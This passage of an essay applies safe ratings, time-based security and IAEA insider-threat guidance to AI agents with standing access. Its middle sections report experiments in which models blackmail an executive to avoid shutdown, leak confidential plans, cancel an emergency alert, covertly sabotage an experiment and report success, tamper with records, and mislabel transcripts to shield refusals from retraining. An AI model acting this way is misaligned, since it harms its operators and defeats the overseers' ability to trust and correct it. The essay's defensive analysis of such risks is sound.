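# Insider access and unlimited working time: what deployed AI agents do to time-based security ratings

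## What a safe rating measures and what it assumes about the attacker

A burglary-resistant safe is a steel or composite container that slows down anyone who tries to force it open. Testing laboratories rate a safe for 15, 30 or 60 minutes if trained testers with a fixed list of tools fail to get into it within that much working time. In the United States, the tests follow UL 687, a standard from the product-testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and insurers use the ratings to decide how much cash or jewellery they will cover in a given safe.

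In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) argued that the safe trade defines its attackers far more precisely than computer security does. Safe engineers state what skill and equipment they expect an attacker to have, and they treat security as a trade-off they can measure in time.

Security ratings in minutes are hard to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or company software. An instance is one running copy of an agent, and many can run at once. Standing access is permission that stays in force between tasks. A company that gives an agent standing access may leave it logged in for months, in many instances, on work that nobody reviews line by line. If such an agent did something harmful, it would resemble an employee with a key more than a burglar with a drill. We need to know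 what the minutes on a safe mean before we can judge how useful they are against such an agent, and how else to rate protection if they aren't.

### The classes of UL 687

The *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), published by UL's standards-writing body, ULSE, covers ten classes of combination-locked safe. Nearly all the class names are codes. TL means tool-resistant, TRTL means torch- and tool-resistant, and TXTL means torch-, explosive- and tool-resistant. The number after the letters is the length of the test in minutes. A final X6 means that the testers may attack all six sides; without it, the class covers only the door and front face. *UL Rated Safes*, by the safe maker American Security, expands TL as "tool latency". That isn't UL's term, but it is arguably a better name for what the test measures.

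| Class | Tools in the test | Minutes | Surfaces under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools, picks, portable electric tools, drills, pressure devices | 15 | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | The same, plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws | 30 | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30X6 | Tools and cutting torches | 30 | All six sides |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 | All six sides |

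The TL-15 test limits hammers to 8 pounds, pry bars to 5 feet long and drill bits to half an inch across. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, a dealer's guide, compares the equipment to what a construction site or hardware store would have, and lists an allowance of 8 ounces of nitroglycerin for the TXTL-60 test.

The ratings also define entry, which doesn't require emptying the safe. Under the label text in American Security's *What Level of Protection Is Right for You?*, entry means opening the door or making a 6-square-inch hole through the door or front face (or, for an X6 class, the body). According to Safe and Vault Store, the opening is meant to be large enough for a thief to take out valuables, and its size varies by product, from 2 square inches on some safes to 96 on a vault.

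Two people carry out each TL test. According to American Security, they see the drawings and engineering specifications beforehand and get about 20 minutes to plan. UL 1037, UL's related standard for lighter household containers, has similar requirements, which Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2019) reprints. At the two higher attack levels, the party consists of "two experienced operators under the supervision of a test director", and it must know how the product is built. At the lowest level, a single operator works for five minutes with hand tools and a small drill.

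The household standard also shows that the minutes mean little without the rest of the description, since two containers can both "resist for ten minutes" and differ a good deal in strength. UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017) explains that UL used to have one five-minute test for all residential security containers and added two harder levels in 2016. Both new levels last ten minutes, but at the top level the technicians have more aggressive tools and need to make a hole of only 2 square inches instead of 6.

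The test clock counts only net working time, the time during which a tool is in use on the safe. It stops when a tester puts down the drill to pick up a saw, and American Security reports that a five-minute test can easily take ten minutes or more of elapsed time. "Net working time" is UL's term. ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004), the equivalent standard for bank vaults, bases its classes on "net working time to effect entry".

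Leaving pauses out of the rating makes it cautious for an ordinary burglary, because a real burglar's pauses use up the night just as his drilling does. It also means that some of the protection a safe maker sells hardly affects the rating. American Security, for example, builds its walls from layers of steel and fill so that an attacker has to keep changing tools. The time this takes matters to a burglar who expects the police but hardly matters to someone who has the whole weekend.

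A pass is also fairly weak evidence. Safe and Vault Store counts more than fifty ways of attacking a safe and says that testers usually try two or three, chosen based on what they know about the product. If none of these gets them in, the safe earns its rating. The testers don't learn whether they would have needed 31 minutes or 90. "TL-30" therefore means roughly that skilled people with the listed tools, using the attacks they thought most promising, needed more than 30 minutes of tool work on the door.

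### Why the rating is a delay

According to Blaze, safes differ in how long it should take to get in, what resources the attacker needs and what evidence the attack leaves. The rating doesn't mean that the safe keeps people out, and people do get in when they have enough time. Safe and Vault Store employs safecrackers who open safes for customers who have locked themselves out. With the right tools and no hurry, the job often takes them between one and eight hours.

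Writers on safes disagree about whether the rating is a minimum. JCK's *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, an article in a jewellery-trade magazine, treats it as one because UL's experts work in ideal laboratory conditions, and a typical burglar might need three or four times as long. Blaze says it isn't a lower bound in the computer science sense, because a better tool or a technique unknown at the time of the test could cut the time substantially. He doesn't think it works as an upper bound either, because few burglars could match test conditions that favour the attacker so heavily. He would use the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes, and as rough lower bounds only if tools stop improving.

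UL's conduct supports Blaze here, because a rating that was a true minimum would not need renewing. UL reviews its listed security products every seven years. Steve Schmit, who ran the safe-testing programme, told JCK that criminals' tools kept improving and that products which had passed in the past needed testing again. In July 2000 UL warned insurers and jewellers that two safes with a TRTL-15X6 label might not give the protection that buyers expected, and it suspended the manufacturer's use of the label on them.

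A safe can take much longer to open in the field than its laboratory rating suggests. Blaze notes that some containers for classified US government papers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, but that opening one outside a laboratory may still take an hour or more and attract a lot of attention. Both the delay and the attention help protect the papers, although the rating includes neither.

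### Delay, detection and response

A delay helps only if someone comes before it runs out. The security writer Winn Schwartau turned this into a condition for what he calls time-based security. Let P be the protection time, meaning how long a barrier delays an attacker; D the detection time, meaning how long the defender takes to notice the attack; and R the reaction time, meaning how long the defender takes to stop the attack after noticing it. The defender is secure when

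P > D + R.

His first example is a jewellery store with a plate-glass window. One hammer blow breaks the glass, so P is 0. The alarm goes off within a second, so D is 1 second. The robbers reckon that the police need two minutes to arrive, so R is 120 seconds. Because P is 0, the condition fails, and Schwartau then calls the sum of D and R the exposure, E, which is 121 seconds here. The owner and the insurer then have to ask how much jewellery the robbers can carry off in that time.

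He then applies the same arithmetic to a computer network. Nobody has measured how long a firewall or a password holds, so he cautiously sets P to 0 again. Suppose an intrusion-detection system notices an attack in 10 seconds, alerting a member of staff takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 minutes to get where they can act, and fixing the problem takes another 2. Exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau asks administrators how much damage a "bad guy" could do with unlimited access for that long, and adds that he is not looking at the insider problem yet. An insider is someone with authorised access who could use it to cause or assist harm. D is the problem with insiders, because their presence sets off no alarm.

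Engineers who protect nuclear sites start the clock at a different point, when the intruder is detected. In slides from Sandia (2024), the American nuclear-weapons laboratory, the time guards need to reach the target must be shorter than the delay remaining on the intruder's path. The slides summarize the rule as "There is no delay without detection". A tripped sensor does not count as detection until an operator has looked at the video and decided whether there is a threat.

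For a single barrier, the two conditions are the same inequality. Subtracting D from both sides of Schwartau's version gives P − D > R, where P − D is the remaining delay and R is the response time. The conditions differ in practice when the intruder has several barriers to cross, because the sensor's position then matters. In *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, Betts (1990) describes a building with three layers (the outer surfaces, the surfaces of the room, and the safe) and counts a layer's delay only if the intruder is detected before breaching that layer.

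Suppose the outer wall takes an intruder 4 minutes to get through, the room 6 and the safe 30. A sensor that detects the intruder at the outer wall, before any cutting starts, leaves the defender 40 minutes to respond. A motion detector inside the room leaves 30, because the intruder has already got through the outer wall and into the room. A contact switch that trips when the safe door opens leaves no time, even though the barriers delayed the intruder by the same 40 minutes.

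Betts also says that a layer delays an attacker only as long as its weakest component does, which bears on what X6 means. A TL-30 safe has a 30-minute door, but according to American Security its body has to hold for only 5 minutes, in what seems to be a check that the walls are as good as an inch of steel. If the safe is freestanding, the defender should count on only 5 minutes. This changes when a safe is sunk into a wall or floor, so makers of these safes often put barrier material only in the door, as Blaze explains.

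#### One safe, with and without an alarm

Suppose burglars attack a shop's TL-30X6 safe, which is rated for 30 minutes on every side, and they work as well as UL's testers and never pause. An alarm company confirms the break-in 2 minutes after the first tool touches the safe, and the police arrive 12 minutes later. P is 30, D is 2 and R is 12, so D + R is 14 and the police arrive 16 minutes before the safe would be open. Sandia's method gives the same margin, because 28 minutes of delay remain at detection and the response takes 12. The police would still arrive in time if the alarm were confirmed at any point before minute 18. Confirmation at minute 20 would be too late to stop the theft, because the police would arrive 2 minutes after the safe was open.

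Without an alarm, the safe and its label are the same, but D lasts until somebody unlocks the shop. If the burglars start at five on Friday afternoon and the owner comes back at nine on Monday morning, D is 64 hours, or 128 times the safe's 30 minutes. (Sixty-four hours is also the longest notification delay that Schwartau mentions for computer networks.) Under Sandia's rule, none of the safe's 30 minutes count as delay.

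Burglars with 64 hours may prefer not to cut into the safe. Blaze reports that a motor on the dial can search the usable combinations of most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend. This normally takes longer than breaking through the container, so it is no use to a burglar with half an hour, but one with 64 hours could do it and leave no hole in the door. The rating comes from testing steel against power tools, so it doesn't measure how long the lock would withstand this search.

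Insurers don't fully follow the strict rule of "no delay without detection", if the dealer's figures are a fair guide. Safe and Vault Store suggests keeping contents worth up to $375,000 in a TL-30 safe with a burglar alarm and up to $195,000 in one without. For a TL-30X6, the figures are $500,000 and $275,000. It describes these as guidelines only, drawn from years of conversations with insurance underwriters. Under the strict rule, the limit for an unalarmed TL-30 should be no higher than for a cheap lockbox, which the same guide puts at $5,000. The rule therefore doesn't explain why the better safes keep about half their limit without an alarm.

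One likely reason is that few burglars are as good as UL's testers. Another is that burglars set themselves a deadline. Schwartau's robbers leave after two minutes because they assume the police are coming, and JCK's reasons for wanting a longer rating include burglars fleeing as well as police or guards arriving. A burglar who can't be sure there is no alarm will often act as though there is one, so even a safe without an alarm gets some protection from the burglar's fear of being caught. The attack window, the limited period in which the defender expects an attacker to work before leaving or being caught, therefore depends partly on the defender's alarm and partly on that fear.

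### The assumptions behind the minutes

Anyone who relies on a time rating makes at least six assumptions about the attack. Some come from how UL runs its test, and others from how defenders use the rating.

A safe rating assumes that the attacker is not authorized to open the safe. It does not measure resistance to someone who has the combination, such as a shop manager who gets in within a minute every morning. The trade addresses the risk from staff with other equipment, which does not increase the time in a safe's TL class. JCK describes time locks that keep a safe shut outside set hours, even to someone who knows the combination, and electronic locks that can require two people, impose a waiting period or record who opened the door and when.

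Defenders who put the rating into P > D + R assume that the attack is continuous. The rating itself doesn't require this, because the test counts only net working time, and a tester could in principle pause for a week without changing the count. The assumption usually holds for a burglar cutting into the door, since someone would normally notice the groove before he could come back another day to continue. Blaze points out that locks are the exception, because an attacker can work out a combination by careful handling of the dial over several interrupted sessions. He calls this an especially serious threat in some environments.

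A TL rating is based on a crew of two, who can put in at most an hour of labour in a 30-minute test. UL has no class for a crew of twenty, and twenty people could hardly all drill the same door at once. Ratings for government vault doors count man-hours and man-minutes, but a TL class gives only the minutes, so the reader has to know the crew size.

The ratings also assume that somebody could see or hear the attack. In the trade's terms, as Blaze sets them out, forced entry leaves obvious evidence, covert entry leaves evidence that an expert would find but an ordinary user would miss, and surreptitious entry leaves none. The TL, TRTL and TXTL tests cover forced entry with saws, torches and even explosives, which are loud, bright and would look suspicious to a passer-by. The noise helps people detect the attack. Schwartau can put the detection time, D, at one second for the jewellery store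 largely because smashing a plate-glass window is so loud.

The safe is undamaged when the work starts. The class describes a sound product, and it can't carry over to one that somebody has already half drilled. With forced attacks the defender even gets some help from failed attempts. Many safes contain relockers, devices that jam the door bolts when they sense punching, heat or a drill going through a glass plate. After a clumsy first try the safe may be harder to open than before. (It will also be harder for the owner to open, which at least makes sure that the owner finds out.)

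The rating also assumes that a response is on its way. Betts has the designer start with the response time, then add up the layers of delay and compare the total with it. The label requirements for a TL safe reflect the same assumption. The safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it, because a thief who takes it away can work on it for as long as he likes, with no alarm sounding and no police coming. UL tries to keep the safe in place rather than rate the steel against that thief.

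These assumptions depend on one another. The attacker has to work continuously because force leaves visible damage, which somebody will find if the attack is interrupted. A response comes because somebody has seen or heard something. The shop manager who decides to steal has the combination, which breaks all of these assumptions except the one about crew size. Opening the door makes no unusual noise and does no damage. The manager can take a little each week and go home in between, and nobody calls the police because a manager at an open safe looks normal.

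### What the testers already know

A UL safe's 30-minute rating already assumes an attacker who knows how the safe is built, so an employee's knowledge of its construction adds little to the danger. UL's testers have the drawings and specifications, including the exact thickness and composition of the walls, and Safe and Vault Store says that they can take a safe apart before the test to see how it works. Real burglars have much less information. Safe and Vault Store's *Steel Thickness* explains that most manufacturers keep the wall figures secret, partly to keep competitors from copying them and partly because a burglar could use them to estimate how long the job would take.

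The same goes for skill and, within the limits of the list, for tools. This is a sound way to rate a barrier, and computer security has a similar method. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, evaluators score an attacker's time, expertise, knowledge and equipment together as "attack potential". A defender who learns that an attacker is clever, well equipped and familiar with the design has no reason to lower a TL-30 safe's rating, because UL has already allowed for such an attacker.

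The drawings may not show where the relockers are in a particular safe. Blaze writes that on some higher-end safes the maker places them at random, differently in each unit. Someone who knows the design still doesn't know where the glass plates sit in the safe in front of him, so he has to drill more cautiously and through more hard steel. A locksmith who had serviced that safe might know. But only some expensive safes have this feature, and the placement is a secret about one unit, more like its combination than part of the design.

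UL's testers don't get the combination or a long series of unnoticed visits. Either would make the test meaningless as a test of steel, so UL has good reason to leave them out, and the omission matters little to a jeweller who worries mainly about burglars. But a company that gives an AI agent standing access hands over something close to the combination on the first day, and if nobody reviews most of the agent's work, the company also allows the unnoticed visits.

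## Whether a deployed AI agent is an insider

Operators of nuclear sites also have to plan for threats from people who already have access. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an insider as "an individual with authorized access" to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information, who "could commit, or facilitate the commission of" a criminal or intentional unauthorised act. The access can be remote, through a computer or network.

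The word "could" in the definition makes opportunity the test, so a technician with a spotless record and no grievance is an insider. The guide has a separate term, "insider adversary", for an insider who does harm on purpose. Operators therefore plan for insiders without having to show that any particular employee is dangerous.

### Attributes and categories

According to the IAEA, an insider has at least one of three advantages over an outsider. Access is permission to enter the areas and use the equipment, information and computer systems that the job requires. Authority is the power to carry out operations as part of the job, and sometimes to direct other staff. Knowledge is familiarity with the site, its systems and its procedures, possibly enough to get around the protection. One advantage can be enough, as in the IAEA's example of a headquarters manager who has little access to the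 plant but could still issue a counterfeit delivery order.

A software company might have an AI agent work through its bug reports. The agent would hold credentials for the company's source code repository, the cloud account where the company's software runs, and the ticketing system where staff report faults and assign work.

The agent's list of credentials shows that it has access. It may also know more than most employees, since it can read the whole repository and every ticket. Some of those tickets will describe unfixed security flaws. The IAEA wants operators to guard information about vulnerabilities especially closely and compartmentalize it, because it could help someone plan a theft or sabotage.

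Authority is the attribute that varies most. An agent that can only propose changes, each of which an engineer has to accept, has little. An agent that can deploy code, close tickets and assign work to people has about as much as a mid-level engineer. It may also be able to start other agents. *The Agentic Insider* (Udell, 2026) describes chains in which a person gives a task to one agent, which passes it to a second, which deals with a supplier's agent. Each handoff moves the person further from the action.

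The IAEA also sorts insiders by what they do. The table adds a rough counterpart for the coding agent.

| Category | What the insider does | Counterpart for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an adversary without realising it, for example by clicking a disguised link | Follows an instruction that an outsider hid in a ticket |
| Passive | Gives another adversary information and takes no other part | Tells a dishonest employee about an unfixed flaw |
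| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit to carry out or assist the act | Secretly changes code and reports the work as routine |
| Active, violent | Does the same and is willing to use physical force against staff | None, unless the agent controls machinery |

In the guide, the passive and active categories apply only to insiders with awareness, intent and motivation. Nobody can readily establish those for a language model, so for agents the categories are useful only as descriptions of behaviour. According to the guide, a non-violent insider can also be expected to give up when the chance of being identified is high. An employee who is identified could lose their job or go to prison, but it is far from clear what would deter an agent in the same way.

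### The argument and the word "individual"

The case for treating the coding agent as an insider has four premises:

1. The agent has at least one of an insider's attributes.
2. It keeps them between tasks.
3. It might act against the company that runs it.
4. The company observes its work only in part.

If all four are true, the company should assess its protection against the agent as it would against an insider, rather than rely on a rating designed for burglars.

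The agent clearly has the attributes, but the definition covers "an individual", and the IAEA plainly means a person. The measures it suggests would be useless on an AI agent. They include checking criminal records, debts and references before hiring, and using random drug tests, good working conditions and the threat of prosecution for existing staff.

The technical measures carry over to AI agents much better. A lock that accepts a valid credential opens for a program just as it does for a person. The guide treats insiders separately because their access, authority and knowledge let them get past protective measures, and that reason applies whether or not the insider is human.

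A company could reserve the word "insider" for people and treat the agent as equipment belonging to the engineer who set it up. This works when the agent does what the engineer asked. If the engineer tells it to steal data, the engineer is the insider and the agent is a tool. But if the agent does something nobody asked for, an investigation of the engineer will find nothing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) introduces the term "agentic insider threat" for this case, in which the harm comes from the agent's training and there is no outside adversary.

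Udell says many organisations treat agents as ordinary applications when they should govern them like high-risk users with privileged access. He runs Control Risks, a consultancy, so he has an interest in companies taking the problem seriously, but the distinction seems right. An ordinary application does a fixed set of things with its credentials, while an agent can do anything the credentials allow.

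Strictly, then, the coding agent isn't an insider under the nuclear definition. But it has the attributes that make insiders hard to protect against, and those are enough for the first premise.

### Whether the agent keeps its access

The company decides how long the agent holds its credentials, so the second premise is true of only some deployments.

Instead of standing access, a company can grant an agent access per task. The coding agent could receive a cloud credential when it picks up a ticket and lose it when the ticket closes. The IAEA recommends similar limits for people. Insiders should have only the computer privileges essential to their work (the principle of least privilege), and an employee's access to a critical area might be limited to his or her shifts. If a company does this for its agent, the second premise is false for that credential.

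An agent that is given access only for each task would still count as an insider while it held the credential, though it would have less opportunity to misuse that access. The IAEA says that operators should consider vendors, contractors and inspectors as potential insider threats even if they come only periodically.

Many agents start each task without any memory of the last one, but they can pick up earlier work from the records in their workplace. This answers another objection, that such agents can't pursue a plan for months as an employee can. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the model Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had supposedly worked on a project for two months. The session began with a short prompt and a minimal log. The model read the team's messages, found earlier objections attributed to it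 and the project lead's decision to overrule them, and carried on from there.

The researchers wrote those two months of history themselves, so the run shows that a model can take up an old dispute from files, but not that a real agent would develop one over two months of work. Forgetting also helps the defender somewhat, because somebody could find the notes that an agent has to leave for its next session, whereas a human insider can keep the plan in his head.

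### Whether the agent might act against its operator

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the best-known experiments on this question in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). Developers have since replaced the models it tested, so its numbers are out of date, but later work builds on its design.

Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, describes an experiment in which researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, each as an agent that handled email. A typical agent had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, and could read the company's email archive, send messages and run commands. In one scenario, the archive revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and that he planned to shut the agent down and replace it. Some versions included emails in which colleagues had tried and failed to change his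 mind.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, as Nolan reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025).

A second scenario more closely resembled ordinary corporate espionage. The company's new direction conflicted with the agent's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor wrote to ask for confidential plans. The researchers made clear to the model that refusing would not lead to its replacement. According to Salib, all 16 models leaked documents at least sometimes, at rates ranging from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1 and several others. In a third, more extreme scenario, the agent could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved Kyle's life, and on average the models canceled it in about 60% of runs.

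In the control runs, which had no threat and no conflict of goals, the only misconduct was one leak in a hundred samples, by Llama 4 Maverick. This is good evidence that the threat or conflict caused the behaviour in the other runs, but it isn't evidence of how often a real agent would behave that way, and Anthropic didn't claim it was. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", as Nolan quotes them, and that a real deployment would usually offer other options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived".

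The technology site The Decoder reports that instructions not to endanger people or disclose confidential information made the behaviour less common but didn't end it. It also reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often in runs where it concluded the situation was real than in runs where it suspected a test. Salib infers that models may behave worse in deployment than in the laboratory. This may be right, but the comparison groups runs by what the model concluded about them, and the less believable runs may also have offered weaker incentives to blackmail.

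#### What later work found

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute blackmail by the Claude 4 models mostly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. They think the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in the fiction it had learned from. If so, the blackmail didn't come from a lasting hidden aim.

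The researchers also tried to train the behaviour away. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also included the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. *Anthropic finds answer*, an article on the German technology site heise, reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation.

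A perfect score on a published test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can stop the misbehavior it measures without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed, but in situations unlike its training scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

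AI agents continued to misbehave in new scenarios in 2026. In the simulation with the two-month history, the Gemini agent secretly sabotaged an experiment it had objected to, reported the run as a success, and admitted this only when the project lead asked directly. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1. The other ten models often interfered without permission, but they told the team and did nothing covert in their 200 runs.

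The same researchers found that an agent can do harm by obeying. In a simulated fraud, a founder asked the agent on his laptop to tidy up records of a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In another run, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. The founder would see only the warning as the act of a disloyal insider, but a company would have reason to worry about both the tampering and the warning.

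#### How much weight the simulations can bear

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, writes that its assessment of AI companies "did not put much weight" on this kind of evidence, which includes tests of models' propensities and synthetic demonstrations of misalignment. The report gives no reason, but the caveats in Lynch and colleagues suggest some. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted the details to particular models, so a low failure rate may only mean that they hadn't found the right scenario for that model. The models may also have recognised the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounted for nearly all the covert sabotage, produced text saying that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs.

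METR relied more on actual incidents. It reported that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks, but that it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

Good behaviour in tests should be treated with the same caution. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and said that the report's conclusions about the model's propensity for misaligned actions might be overconfident, partly because the model might recognise when it was being evaluated. METR still thought the model was unlikely to have serious hidden misalignment.

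*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* goes too far in the other direction by claiming that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because such an agent by definition behaves correctly until it is deployed. This is true only because of how the survey defines the term, and the definition doesn't show that any such agents exist. The models that blackmailed Kyle did so in an evaluation, so evaluations can detect some insider threats.

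Harmful intent therefore remains unproven, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely a company's coding agent is to act against it deliberately. But the third premise is only that the agent might act against the company, and the experiments are enough to support that. Nuclear operators lock up material that their own staff handle without waiting for stronger proof. The unwitting category doesn't require intent. If an outsider tricks the coding agent into copying the customer database, the company loses the same data as it would if the agent had schemed to take it.

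### Whether anyone is watching

In some ways an agent is easier to supervise than an employee. A company can record every command the agent runs and every file it opens, pause it in the middle of a task and restore the code to yesterday's version. No employer could do this with a person. This ease of supervision is the strongest objection to the comparison, and the fourth premise may be false for a company that fully uses these controls.

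Most of these powers depend on someone reading the record. Under Sandia's rule, an alarm counts only once someone has assessed it, so an unread log does not count as detection. Even reading the log may not be enough, because the IAEA explains that outsiders are detected when someone notices they have got through a protective measure, and an insider may never have to break through one. Udell makes the same point about agents, whose actions can look legitimate because the agents have permission to take them. A log entry showing that the coding agent opened the customer database looks the same whether the agent was fixing a fault or stealing the data.

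Companies can use other models to read the logs, and METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality. A model that reviews logs can also mislabel them. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether that model had complied. They told the reviewing models that examples labelled non-compliant would be used to train the refusal out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

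The refusals were selected to be ones that Claude models tend to approve of, so these rates don't carry over to everyday log review. A stricter definition of compliance cut the error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then declined to give a valid label in most calls. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that an automated reviewer is neutral about what it reviews.

Rolling back can restore altered code, but it can't unsend an email or retrieve data that has left the company's systems. In the simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 had sent a misleading notice to all 11 investors before anyone questioned the figures.

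### The protection time of a barrier the agent may pass

If a company accepts all four premises for its coding agent, the first value to change is P, the protection time. A barrier that the agent is authorised to pass doesn't delay it, so P is 0 whatever the barrier's rating. Likewise, a TL-30 safe doesn't delay a shop manager who is allowed to open it. The IAEA recognises the same problem in computer systems, where delays may not work against an insider who can use existing credentials to gain privileged access.

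For a target behind several barriers, the calculation is

P for the agent = the sum of the delays at the barriers its credentials don't open.

In the three-layer building from the previous section, a burglar faces 40 minutes of delay. A cleaner with keys to the building and the room faces only the safe's 30 minutes, and the manager, who also has the combination, faces none.

The same reasoning applies to the coding agent, although nobody has measured the delays. Suppose an outsider would need 8 hours to get into the company's network, 20 to get into the cloud account and 12 to get into the customer database, or 40 hours in all. The agent's credentials cover the network and the cloud account, so only the database's 12 hours remain. If its cloud credentials also allow it to reset the database password, it faces no delay at all. The company therefore has to count as open every barrier that the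 agent could open for itself, even those it has no password for today.

Written rules don't change P. Suppose a company instructs an agent to stay out of a database but gives it credentials that open the database. The agent can get in without permission, so P is still 0. The instruction might influence whether the agent tries, but it can't slow the agent down if it does.

When P is 0, Schwartau's condition P > D + R fails, as it did for the jewellery store's window. A faster alarm would reduce the damage, but no alarm could satisfy the condition. This fits the IAEA's advice that measures for computer systems should emphasise prevention, and detection and response even more.

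Standing access keeps P at 0 all the time. If the agent needs the cloud account for 20 minutes a day, five days a week, it could do its work with access for 100 of the week's 10,080 minutes, or about 1%. Outside those minutes, the account's protection would apply to the agent again, much as a time lock keeps out a manager who knows the combination. This only works if the agent can't renew its own access. If an automatic system approves every request, the agent can get into the account whenever it asks, with only a few seconds' delay.

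However, cutting the agent's access to 1% of the week doesn't cut the risk by the same proportion. An outsider who steals the agent's credentials at a random moment will probably find they don't work. But the agent gets 100 minutes of access every week as part of its job, and could wait for them. The IAEA lists the ability to choose the best time to act among an insider's advantages.

Ratings still apply to the barriers beyond the agent's permissions. If the customer database really is closed to the agent, the 12 hours still count, assuming that whoever estimated them allowed for an attacker starting inside the cloud account. These barriers also help with detection. The IAEA recommends dividing up areas, duties and information partly because an insider will then probably have to go beyond normal authorised activities to succeed. Unlike a visit to the repository, an attempt to force the database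 would look wrong in the log.

Even the 12-hour figure is based on an attack with a beginning and an end. The IAEA warns that an insider can spread the necessary actions over a long period and take them in an unpredictable order, so a timeline may not suit the analysis.

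## What months of unobserved work do to a time rating

A burglar has to finish in one visit, but a storekeeper with a key can take a little every week. The IAEA calls these abrupt and protracted theft, and wants nuclear operators to plan for both. An abrupt theft removes a target, or a significant quantity of nuclear material, in a single act. A protracted theft is a series of removals, possibly small, from one or more locations.

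The distinction also applies to other kinds of harm. An AI agent that copied a company's whole customer database in one night would be acting abruptly. Copying a few hundred records a day for a year would be protracted, as would weakening a program through a long series of minor changes.

According to the IAEA, an insider can carry each small amount of material off the site as he takes it, or hide the amounts on site and remove them all later. He can tamper with equipment long before he sabotages anything. He can also do one thing and wait to see whether anyone reacts. This is why the guide warns that a timeline may not suit the analysis.

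Schwartau's condition, P > D + R, needs a timeline because the defender counts D from the start of the attack. A burglar's attack starts when the tool touches the safe, but an insider's early steps may be an ordinary part of the job. Even afterwards, an investigator may struggle to say which of those steps began the attack.

Small removals are also a problem because operators match protection to value. The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories, with lighter protection for the lower ones, and warns that an insider could collect enough lower-category material to reach a higher category. A company makes a similar mistake if it protects each customer record according to the value of a single record when its agent can read all of them, one at a time.

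### When detection time has no limit

If D has no upper limit, no finite P is guaranteed to exceed D + R, and a stronger barrier only makes the attacker take longer to get through.

A night watchman who worked on a TL-30 safe for ten minutes a night would reach its 30-minute rating on the third night, because UL's clock stops between sessions. A safe in UL's longest class, 60 minutes, would last six nights. To last a year, a safe would need a rating of almost 61 hours.

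The example works only if the damage lasts from one night to the next and nobody sees it. A partly drilled hole would last, but the watchman would have to hide it every morning. Some barriers are reset between attempts, so work from earlier nights is lost, as when the owner of a lock changes its combination.

What the defender needs to limit is the undetected working time: the total work an attacker completes before anyone notices, summed over all sessions and, for an AI agent, over all instances. If a single attacker works for w hours a day and D days pass before anyone notices, then

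undetected working time = w × D.

A barrier that takes P hours of work to break is in danger once w × D reaches P. Pauses in the work add no protection in this calculation.

Pauses can still help the defender, because they give people more time to notice the attack. The watchman's three sessions span 48 hours and 10 minutes, about 96 times as long as a continuous attack would take. A shopkeeper who looked closely at the door each morning would have two chances to find the damage. The police could then take all day to arrive, since the watchman wouldn't start again until night. Working slowly therefore helps the watchman only if it makes the attack much harder to notice.

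In practice, nobody knows D in advance. It could be an hour or ten years. A defender can only estimate how likely someone is to notice the attacker before they have done P hours of work.

### Repetition and the chance of being noticed

The IAEA tells evaluators to consider that detection becomes more likely as an insider repeats an action. An insider who steals a little at a time has to get through periodic inventories, keep the records consistent and hide what he has accumulated so far. The IAEA's guide gives no formula for this, but the basic arithmetic is simple.

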